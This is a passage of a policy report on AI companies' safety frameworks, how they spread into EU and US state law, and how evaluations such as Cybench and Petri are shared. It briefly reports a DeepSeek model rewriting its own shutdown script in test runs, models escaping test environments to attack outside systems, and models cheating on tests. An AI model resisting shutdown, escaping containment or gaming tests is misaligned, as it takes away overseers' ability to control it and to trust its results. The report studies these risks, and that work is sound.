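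The standard is also open to dispute. Airlines and nuclear operators developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, and they can estimate how often a part fails. An AI developer has no comparable record for estimating the yearly chance that its model will help someone start a pandemic. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, so a score of 34 per cent does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what it reasonably could. This objection applies less to the peer ceiling, because each commitment in it already appears in some AI company's framework.

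Another limit is that SaferAI graded the companies' documents rather than their conduct. It gave credit for having a threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results, but xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card). A company with careful staff but a sparse document would score too low.

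### Broader indexes and the direction of change

Three other studies cover more than the frameworks. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded companies' safety practices using public documents and the companies' survey answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies disclose about their main models, from training data to use by customers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that companies had kept eight promises first made in 2023, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights.

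| | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index | White House study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Indicators | 37 | 100 | 30 |
| Scoring | Letter grades | Yes or no | Yes or no |
| Highest | Anthropic, C+ | IBM, 95 out of 100 | OpenAI, 83% |
| Lowest | Mistral, F | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Apple, 13% |
| Average | About D+ | 41 | 53% |
| Change since the previous edition | One company up, three level, four down | Down from 58 | No earlier edition |

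The AI Safety Index grades safety frameworks separately. In July 2026 Anthropic received B-, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C and Meta C-. DeepSeek and Mistral received the lowest grade, F. Mistral had promised a framework under the Seoul commitments but had not published one when SaferAI did its study. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C in about seven months, xAI's fell from D to F, and Meta's rose from D to D+.

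Small changes in a panel's grades could reflect the reviewers' changing impressions as much as changes in what companies do. The reviewers' main complaint was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all, they found, weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger points. This complaint has firmer support because readers can compare the old and new policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the retreat as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

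Public grading may still get companies to share information. Cumming reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025) that five leading companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in the previous edition.

The Transparency Index's average score fell much more steeply, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but part of the drop comes from changes in the method. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and some of the others became stricter. The researchers also added companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which came joint last. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also warns about the changed criteria.

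Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from fourteen, and several declined to take part. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, which is hard to attribute to the new indicators alone, since Amazon lost only 2 points and Anthropic 5.

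For developers that want to reuse a rival's tests, the details matter more than the average score. Wan and colleagues counted an evaluation as reproducible only if the developer had published its code and prompts. They found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat their tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so outsiders could not judge how much contamination had raised the scores.

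Of the three studies, the White House study comes closest to testing whether companies keep their promises, but it was limited to public evidence up to the end of 2024. The companies averaged 17 per cent on protecting model weights, and eleven of the sixteen scored 0. A score of 0 means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't show that the company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, although at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators on the subject.

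A high score can mislead too. The companies had promised to protect children without defining what that meant. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the promises.

Vague wording also made the scoring less reliable. Two researchers scored every item independently and initially agreed on 75.6 per cent. The Transparency Index, which has more exact criteria, had 89.4 per cent agreement. In both studies, scorers guessing at random in the same proportions would have agreed about half the time, so the difference is larger than it looks. The studies differ in other ways, but Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of their disagreements. If two researchers with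 the same documents cannot agree on whether a company has kept a promise, a rival will struggle to work out what adopting the same promise would involve.

### Vague wording as deliberate flexibility

Companies can reply, as Microsoft did about its qualitative thresholds, that they keep their wording loose on purpose while the science is young. Models gain abilities that nobody predicted, and a rigid rule could tie a company to the wrong measurement for years. Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but they think it suits outside accountability less well, because regulators and the public need to know in advance what a company will do. A developer who wants to copy a framework needs the same information.

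Two commitments about AI that speeds up AI research provide a fair test of this reply. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework described a model that could substantially accelerate progress, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In version 3.0, the company removed the number and referred only to substantial acceleration "from historical rates". One of OpenAI's thresholds is much more exact. It applies when a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months.

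Suppose a company's research is running at three times its old pace. It has not reached OpenAI's threshold, and anyone with the same figures could confirm that. It has passed the example in Google DeepMind's older text. Whether it meets the newer text's threshold depends on what the company considers substantial.

There is some reason to favor flexibility here. Google DeepMind may have learned that doubling was a poor warning sign, and OpenAI's figure could be precise but wrong. If a threefold acceleration is already dangerous, OpenAI's threshold is too high, yet SaferAI's method would still give OpenAI credit for specifying a number. OpenAI would also have to decide what counts as a generation.

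Doubt about the right number is a reason to publish a provisional one and revise it openly, as Anthropic did when it lengthened the interval between its rounds of tests. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for Google DeepMind's change. A rival can adopt OpenAI's fivefold figure or argue for a lower one, but the newer Google DeepMind text describes a concern and gives no threshold.

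Scientific uncertainty does not justify some other vague wording. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. By August, xAI had changed the text to "we may notify", although deciding whether to call the police does not require better science.

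## How frameworks spread to other companies and into law

Many of the frameworks are vague, but they share an outline that now also appears in European guidance and three American state laws. The dates of the documents show part of how the outline spread.

Anthropic developed its first policy with METR, and later in September 2023 METR published a general proposal for similar policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) credits Holden Karnofsky with setting out the structure these policies share. Karnofsky, who went on to lead Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, called this structure an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place. People who disagree about whether a danger is close can still agree on such a rule. Karnofsky also thought voluntary adoption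 could give later regulators a prototype.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks after Anthropic did. When METR first compared the documents in August 2024, it noted that only these three companies had released detailed policies before the Seoul summit.

At that summit, in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. They promised to assess the risks of their models throughout development and use, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, and to publish a framework.

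The Seoul text keeps Anthropic's if-then structure but lets each signatory choose its own dangers and levels of ability, whereas Anthropic had named specific ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and proposals on frontier AI and ranks the Seoul text as one of the two lightest. The paper suggests that the text reflects negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

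### Signatories with and without a framework

| Status | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework before the summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Published one afterwards | Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Published something related | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing by METR's count | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

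The table follows METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM summarised its existing governance practices but did not address severe risks in a framework, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR (2025) earlier described both documents as similar responses to the Seoul commitments. Zhang and colleagues are stricter, counting both companies among the eight signatories, out of twenty, that broke their promise. They gave that figure in June 2026 but took it from METR's December 2025 comparison.

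A company can also publish a framework without carrying it out. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) used companies' survey answers to judge how far they had implemented their frameworks. It rated Anthropic and xAI as having substantially done so and OpenAI as in the process, but could not determine the status of Google DeepMind or Meta. xAI's rating shows how little survey answers can establish, because xAI released Grok 4 without a model card.

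*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Mistral signed another pledge in November 2026, joining OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in promising shutdown mechanisms for AI. It also reported that the French group CeSIA thought the pledge lacked enforcement power. A company risks very little by signing if nobody acts when it fails to deliver, and the Seoul commitments had no penalty for signatories that published nothing.

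DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had not signed the Seoul commitments, was the most notable newcomer of late 2026. It published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December, bringing the number of developers with some kind of published framework to at least thirteen.

### Chinese developers

METR lists all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) among the companies that have not published a safety framework. Chinese developers have had to follow many other rules, but these mostly concern different harms. Under measures from August 2023, a company must register a public-facing generative model and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers matters such as socialist values, discrimination and reliability.

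Chinese companies' voluntary pledges came closer to the Western frameworks. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, pledged to test models before release and throughout their use. A July 2025 version also covered the misuse of AI in high-risk fields, and five more companies signed. But Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any risk evaluation results.

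In July 2025, Concordia and the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the nearest Chinese counterpart to Anthropic's policy, as a model for developers to adopt. Under the framework, an AI model that approaches a "yellow line" threshold needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on further development or release. A model crosses one of the biological red lines if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents. To check for this, the framework recommends existing public question sets, including LAB-Bench, which Anthropic had also used.

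DeepSeek's policy refers to the red lines in version 2.0 of this framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). An explicit reference is much stronger evidence of borrowing than a similarity between two texts.

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the four risks DeepSeek covers as cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI developers names almost the same four, but adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological ones. Of these matches, manipulation best suggests that DeepSeek drew on the Code, because the American state laws leave it out. However, Google DeepMind's framework also covers manipulation, so DeepSeek could have found the idea in several places.

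DeepSeek did devise its own system for deciding which models to release as open weights, meaning files that anyone can download and run. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the Chinese business journalist 刘 (2026) reports that DeepSeek assigns one of three tiers separately for each of the four risks.

| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
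| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models that companies keep behind controlled access | Further analysis against the red lines, strict mitigation and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above those leading models | Evaluations that show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line, plus committee approval |

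The tiers shift as other companies release better models, so a model that would be L2 today could be L1 a year from now without having become any safer. The same could happen under Meta's thresholds. DeepSeek limits this weakness by testing in all four areas every model whose weights it plans to release. It also tests without the filters it runs on its own servers, since those filters are not released with the weights.

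About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of test runs without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them. The criticism may have led DeepSeek to publish sooner, although writing a 12-page policy and setting up a committee of at least seven people would probably take more than a week.

### How the capability threshold became a legal term

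The capability threshold is a good element to follow because it appears at every stage, with small but important changes.

| Text | What the developer must have | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite | Named levels of ability | Each level has its own required safeguards |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Thresholds at which severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep risk below them |
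| EU Code of Practice, Measure 4.1, July 2025 | Measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including one the model has not reached | The developer estimates when its models will pass the highest tier, so that authorities can plan |
| California's SB 53, section 22757.12(a)(2), September 2025 | A published account of how it defines and assesses its thresholds | The developer must comply with its own account |

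Anthropic wrote an actual threshold of danger, but the later texts don't set one. The Seoul signatories agreed to write their own thresholds, and SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to writing them. At each step the rule became easier for very different companies to accept, but less informative about when any particular company would act. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA signed in Seoul but published frameworks without capability thresholds. They could perhaps reply that the Seoul text refers to thresholds of risk, which a company need not express as capabilities.

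The hypothetical developer Larch set its threshold at "substantial help" to a person with a science degree. That would probably be enough for SB 53 if Larch also explained how its staff decide what is substantial. It would be harder to defend under Measure 4.1, because a tier must be measurable. Larch might have to specify a rise of, say, 20 percentage points in a specified type of trial. Once its model had crossed that line, Larch would need to add a higher tier, so that there was always at least one the model had not reached.

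The Code is voluntary, but it accompanies the EU's AI Act, which is binding. A developer that signs the Code can use it to show that it meets the Act's duties for models with systemic risk, and one that refuses must find another way to show this. Developers therefore have a much stronger reason to follow the Code than the Seoul commitments.

### What the American laws require

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies in full to large frontier developers. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, these are companies that have trained, or are training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many.

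Using estimates that the research group Epoch AI had published by May 2026, CSIS found only three models above California's computing threshold, from OpenAI and xAI, and about fifteen more above the European one. The California count must be too low, since Anthropic prepared a framework specifically to comply with SB 53. Many developers do not disclose how much computing power they use, so outsiders cannot easily check who falls under the law.

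A covered company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and what precautions it will take when a model passes a threshold. The company must disclose whether it uses outside evaluators, but it does not have to use any. The law protects employees who report dangers. The company must normally report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

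The company may publish a redacted or summarised framework to protect sensitive commercial information. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue test and far less for the largest developers. Such companies are unlikely to delay a release because of the fine alone.

Lawmakers reached this modest version after a more demanding one failed. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. In July 2025, legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53, but they removed it before the final vote.

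New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the version legislators first passed, which required companies to have reasonable protections and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 has nearly the same text as SB 53. The New York law is stricter in places, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but it has no whistleblower protections.

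Illinois's law, SB 315, requires the companies it covers to undergo outside audits, a requirement the other two states dropped. CSIS concludes that the most demanding American proposals failed while those close to industry practice became law. Illinois is an important partial exception, because industry had successfully fought the same requirement in New York.

How much these laws achieve will depend on details that officials still have to settle. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a November report on how to implement SB 53 and similar laws, lists three of these: which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how to sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters most for anyone who hopes to learn from the frameworks, because if California accepts a page of generalities, every developer will see that it doesn't have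 to publish more.

Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53's basic design. Governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The law therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own methods and publish evidence about them, while public bodies check the claims. The American Enterprise Institute also considers compulsory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

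Verification is still the weaker half of "trust but verify". Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California requires no audits and sets no standard a model must meet before release. A separate law provides for state-approved auditors, but developers don't have to hire them, and the criteria for approving them are not due until May 2027.

The Governor of California proposed to close much of this gap in November 2026. Besides state-written baseline standards, the recommendations include independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. CSIS had observed months earlier that shutdown rules had lost support, but incidents in which models escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems seem to have revived the idea.

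### Copying, shared advisers or outside demand

Companies might have ended up with similar frameworks because they copied one another, took advice from the same people, or got the same requests from governments. Some evidence supports each explanation.

GovAI reports that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Similar wording across the frameworks gives this some support. Google DeepMind uses the term "Critical Capability Levels", Anthropic used "Capability Thresholds", and Amazon, which published after both companies had frameworks, uses "Critical Capability Thresholds". Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons concerned people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's concerns anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". These overlaps are better evidence of copying than the shared list of dangers, because almost anyone listing ways AI could cause a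 catastrophe would think of pathogens and cyberattacks.

Companies seem to have copied only the outline and some of the terms, and written the definitions themselves. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each use a different baseline for biological weapons, and a company that had simply adapted a rival's text would probably have kept that rival's baseline.

METR's work could explain why company frameworks share an outline, even if no company read another's policy. METR worked with Anthropic on the original framework, published a general proposal for such frameworks, and has since written two examples. It offers the examples as illustrations, not recommendations, and invites developers to ask it for help. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so METR is not the only adviser.

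CSIS extends this explanation to the laws, which it thinks evolved together with company practice through a small circle of people. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, vice-chaired another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the report on which California based its approach. More recently, one contributor to *Trust but Verify* has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California Office of Emergency Services, which the state consulted on its November recommendations.

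The argument that outside demand led companies to publish frameworks rests mostly on timing. Three companies published frameworks in the eight months before the Seoul summit, and nine more, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments, did so in the year and a half after it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI later published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

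Demand from governments is still growing. In September 2026, six developers signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. If frameworks add similar passages on audits over the next year, this commitment will be a more likely cause than anything Anthropic wrote in 2023.

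Outside demand seems the best explanation of whether and when most companies published. It explains much less of what they wrote, because the Seoul text left companies to choose the dangers, levels and tests. Copying and shared advice are more plausible explanations for the content, but the public documents rarely show which of the two was responsible. Outside demand also spread earlier ideas. The governments and companies in Seoul already had three frameworks to draw on, and Anthropic's policy included a threshold that leads to a halt before the Seoul text did.

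Dated drafts would provide better evidence by showing whether a phrase entered a company's framework before or after its staff spoke to METR. A list of the developers METR had advised would let researchers compare their frameworks with those of other companies. Shared unusual wording would point to copying, and a shared mistake would be stronger evidence because companies working independently are unlikely to make the same one.

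If several rivals publish documents like Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, they will probably have copied the idea, since neither the Seoul commitments nor SB 53 requires one. Similar Risk Reports would be weaker evidence of copying because, as GovAI points out, Anthropic's contain much the same information as reports that companies are already expected to produce under California law and the EU Code. Copying can also spread weaker terms, and GovAI worries that companies will follow Anthropic in loosening their promises without adopting the new reports.

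### How a legal duty changes what companies publish

A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks embarrassment. SB 53 also makes it illegal for a company to break promises in its published framework, so its lawyers have a reason to review the full text closely.

Suppose Larch's voluntary framework promises an uplift trial with sixty volunteers before every major release. Only forty people sign up for one trial, and Larch runs it anyway. Under the voluntary framework, Larch can explain the shortfall in a change log, as Anthropic did with its late tests. If the promise is in the framework Larch published under SB 53, the company may owe a penalty. Larch might therefore promise only "appropriate human studies" the next year, even if its scientists still plan to recruit sixty people.

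A company can avoid this choice by keeping two documents. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, prepared a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with it and kept that document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 serves a similar purpose alongside its Preparedness Framework. The website TensorFeed describes the two documents as separate tracks, one a voluntary policy that a company can revise whenever it wants and the other a legal document that it can't quietly abandon.

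This arrangement lets a company include goals it might miss in the voluntary document, while the compliance document sets an enforceable minimum. An ambitious goal may be more useful to other developers than a cautious rule. The risk is that readers will confuse the two documents, or that a company will move its firmest promises to the voluntary one, which it can change freely.

So far, the compliance documents have not simply shrunk to the minimum. OpenAI's covers manipulation and loss of control, which its voluntary policy did not treat as tracked categories, so legal demands appear to have broadened its coverage. But most of the new tiers are only exploratory, and the Future of Life Institute found that the fuller frameworks of 2026 still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. The law may be better at getting companies to address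 a subject than at getting them to be specific about it.

A start-up below the revenue threshold has no duty to publish a framework, but it can see what the largest companies consider legally sufficient. If it copies a compliance document, it gets text that lawyers have checked and regulators may have accepted. A voluntary policy may describe methods in more detail but include promises the start-up lacks the resources to keep.

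The obvious remedy for minimal promises is for the state to set the minimum, as California's November recommendations propose. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to develop binding standards based partly on the best practices in companies' own commitments. SaferAI's peer ceiling suggests that agencies would have plenty to draw on. But a company that expects its most ambitious voluntary promise to become a legal requirement has a reason not to publish it. An agency could reduce that problem by drawing on practices that several companies already follow, or by giving everyone time to catch up, though either approach would raise the standard more slowly.

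## How a published evaluation is reused by other developers

A developer that adopts a rival's thresholds still has to test whether its own model has reached them. It can reuse the rival's evaluation too, but an evaluation has more parts than a written policy. The developer needs the tasks, an environment in which a model can attempt them, and a rule for scoring the attempts. It also needs the elicitation settings, such as which tools the model has and how long it may work, and a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same tasks. Finally, it needs a rule for interpreting the result, because a score of 58 per cent is not in itself a reason to release a model or hold it back.

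Published tests often lack some of these parts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on two shared tests. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from two nonprofits, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. ExploitGym comes from researchers at UC Berkeley and several partners, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Part | VCT | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Multiple-choice virology questions with images | 869 cases based on real software flaws |
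| Environment | None beyond the questions | An isolated container with the flawed program and its source code |
| Scoring rule | Share of correct answers | The agent must read a secret that is off limits to it, and an AI judge must confirm that it used the intended flaw |
| Elicitation settings | Levels of thinking and effort | A limit of two or six hours, with the software's defences on or off |
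| Human baseline | Experts averaged 22.1% | None in Anthropic's account |
| Interpretation | Notable if a model matches the experts' average | No cut-off in Anthropic's account |

Anthropic chose its own cut-off for VCT, and another developer could choose a different one. Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent, so the cut-off no longer helps distinguish between leading models.

Even a company that reruns the same test can get a different result after changing the software that runs it. Anthropic recently updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) so that it could control how much reasoning newer models do. With the old software, Claude Opus 5 scored 59 per cent and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56. With the new software, Opus 5 scored 55 and Mythos 5 scored 59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful for its risk assessment, which seems right, since all four scores are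 far above the experts' average. But a developer using the test to decide which model was better at virology would have ranked them differently depending on the software.

### One test from download to score

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) free evaluation harness, or software for running tests. Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests for it. One of them, Cybench, consists of challenges from four cybersecurity competitions. In each, an agent has to solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text called a flag.

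A developer installs Cybench with one command and starts it with another that specifies the test and model. Inspect works with more than 20 model providers, so switching to another provider's model usually means changing only the model name and access key. When the test starts, Inspect sets up a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with security tools, where the agent attempts the challenges. The final score is the share of challenges the agent solves.

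That sounds simple, but Inspect Evals' *Cybench* lists several settings that can change the score.

An evaluation score depends partly on the set of tasks used. Cybench originally had 40 challenges, but the maintainers removed one in March 2026 because of its software licence. If a model had solved 30 of the 40, including the one removed, its score would drop from 75 per cent to 74.4 per cent (29 out of 39). Challenges also come in variants, including the default hard variant and a solution variant for checking that a challenge can be solved.

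The adopter can also replace the agent, the program that turns the model's replies into actions, and this can greatly affect the results. Suppose one agent counts only the model's turns towards a limit of 100, while another also counts every reply from the computer. The second agent allows the model about half as many turns, so a model that needs 70 turns to solve a challenge will fail under the second for reasons unrelated to its skill.

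Test conditions also depend on the sandbox, which can be Docker or Kubernetes. Docker gives the agent unrestricted internet access, and the user must explicitly acknowledge the risk before running it. Kubernetes can limit which sites the agent reaches. An agent with open access might find a published solution to an old competition. The documentation describes Kubernetes as the default in one place and Docker in another, so two careful teams could test under different conditions while both believing they had used the standard settings.

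With only 39 challenges, a difference in scores may also be due to chance. Suppose model A solves 20 (51 per cent) and model B solves the same 20 plus three more (59 per cent). If the developer treats the scores as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap of 8 points is about 22 points either way. It is better to compare the models challenge by challenge, as *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) recommends. The developer subtracts A's score from B's on each challenge, which gives three ones and 36 zeros, and divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of 39 to get the standard error. The interval shrinks to about 8.5 points either way, but it still just includes zero, so B's lead could be due to chance.

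A useful report includes the settings along with the score. For example, Inspect Evals' page for *CyberGym*, a security test, reports that GPT-4.1 reproduced 11.6 per cent of 1,507 known flaws. It also gives the version of the test, the month of the run, the limit of 202 messages and the command used. Another developer could repeat that run, or at least see where its own differed.

### Keeping the shared tests working

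AISI released its Inspect software in May 2024. Later that year it announced Inspect Evals, a collection of tests built with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research organisation, and Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit. Allaire reports in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that over 50 people had contributed to Inspect by then, including staff of frontier developers and other countries' safety institutes. The collection grew from more than 70 tests in mid-2025 to more than 120 by May 2026.

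Volunteers did much of the work. Arcadia organised them into five-week groups of five to ten engineers under one manager, and each group rewrote published tests to run in Inspect. They then ran leading models on the rewritten tests and checked whether the scores were within 5 per cent of the original results. Abbas and colleagues report that larger gaps were fairly common, because the tests' creators had often not published exact settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

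The check is imprecise, so a faulty version could pass by luck. To save money, volunteers often ran a test on only 10 to 20 per cent of its questions, or spent at most $100. If they sample 100 questions from a test of 1,000 on which the model gets half right, the score from even a perfect version will differ from the full result by more than 5 percentage points about three times in ten.

Abbas and colleagues also ran models without special prompting or tools, to keep comparisons consistent. A developer making a safety decision needs full elicitation, so it can use the collection's tasks and scoring but not its standard settings.

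In a 2025 funding request, Arcadia Impact summarised other problems reported by six staff at AISI and two at its American counterpart, CAISI. Some tests crashed, and others ran but gave misleading scores because a tool was badly configured or a model had found a way to cheat. An update to outside software could also change a test's behaviour without anyone noticing. Users therefore ran their own quality checks, which used up some of the time that sharing was supposed to save. Abbas and colleagues point to a further risk, that an error in a shared version will spread to everyone who uses it, whereas mistakes will differ if each developer writes its own.

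By 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals could no longer keep so many tests working in one package. The project's *About the Register* explains that since 8 May contributors have kept new tests in their own repositories and submitted a short file that points to them. Most quality checks now inform users instead of blocking a submission. This makes tests easier to share but leaves more of the checking to whoever wants to use them. The existing tests work as before. A nonprofit called Generality Labs now maintains them and accepts code only from approved contributors, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

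### Methods that others adapt

Some organisations reuse a method and supply their own tasks. The best-known example is METR's time-horizon method, introduced in March 2025. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, then records how often a model succeeds at each. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took, and reports the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

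A simple version of the curve is p = 1 / (1 + t/h), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes, the chance on a 15-minute task is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80 per cent. On a four-hour task it is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. For its actual curve, METR also estimates how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Time horizons appeal to adopters because hours mean the same thing in any field. AISI has applied them to cybersecurity, and reported in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. Their weakness is that they depend on how long people take to do the same tasks. If AISI had timed people who took twice as long, every horizon would be twice as long, although the models would be no better. Two organisations can therefore compare the growth rates of their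 horizons more reliably than the lengths.

Anthropic has adapted the Capabilities Index, a method from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one number per model. Anthropic's version uses its own internal results and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Mythos 5.1 scored 162 and Opus 5 scored 161, with margins of error several points wide. Anthropic warns that its figures are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, so outsiders cannot use them to rank Anthropic against OpenAI. Anthropic can still use the index to judge whether its own progress is speeding up.

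LAB-Bench shows how an adopted test can drop out of use. The nonprofit FutureHouse published this set of questions on practical biology research, and Anthropic reported scores on parts of it in earlier system cards as evidence about biological risk. By September 2026, Anthropic no longer included it in the biological and chemical risk tests for Mythos 5.1, relying instead on VCT, long virology tasks, work with experts and two design challenges from Dyno Therapeutics. A developer that had copied Anthropic's 2025 tests would now be using an out-of-date set.

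Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates tests for bad behaviour, such as deception or helping with harmful requests, rather than for dangerous abilities. An "auditor" model acts out a scenario with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the conversation. Anthropic used the first release's 111 starting instructions for the auditor to test 14 leading models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make it harder for a model to notice that it was being tested.

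The third version of Petri can test a model with the system prompt (standing instructions) and surrounding software it has in real use. It also works with Bloom, another open tool from Anthropic, which examines one behaviour in depth while Petri covers many. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. AISI made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, which is good evidence of reuse because AISI applied it to a specific purpose of its own.

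A smaller developer that uses Petri gets a working method and a reasonable start on the scenarios, but would have to write the rest to repeat Anthropic's full audit. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenario descriptions, more than ten times as many descriptions as in Petri's first two public releases combined.

### Shared tests in the system cards of September 2026

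Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the two companies' reports show the extent to which rivals were using the same tests by then. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's cyber results, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

| Shared test | Anthropic on Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra |
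|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 222 complete attacks in 410 runs | 100% |
| ExploitGym | More successful attacks than Mythos 5 | 42.4% |
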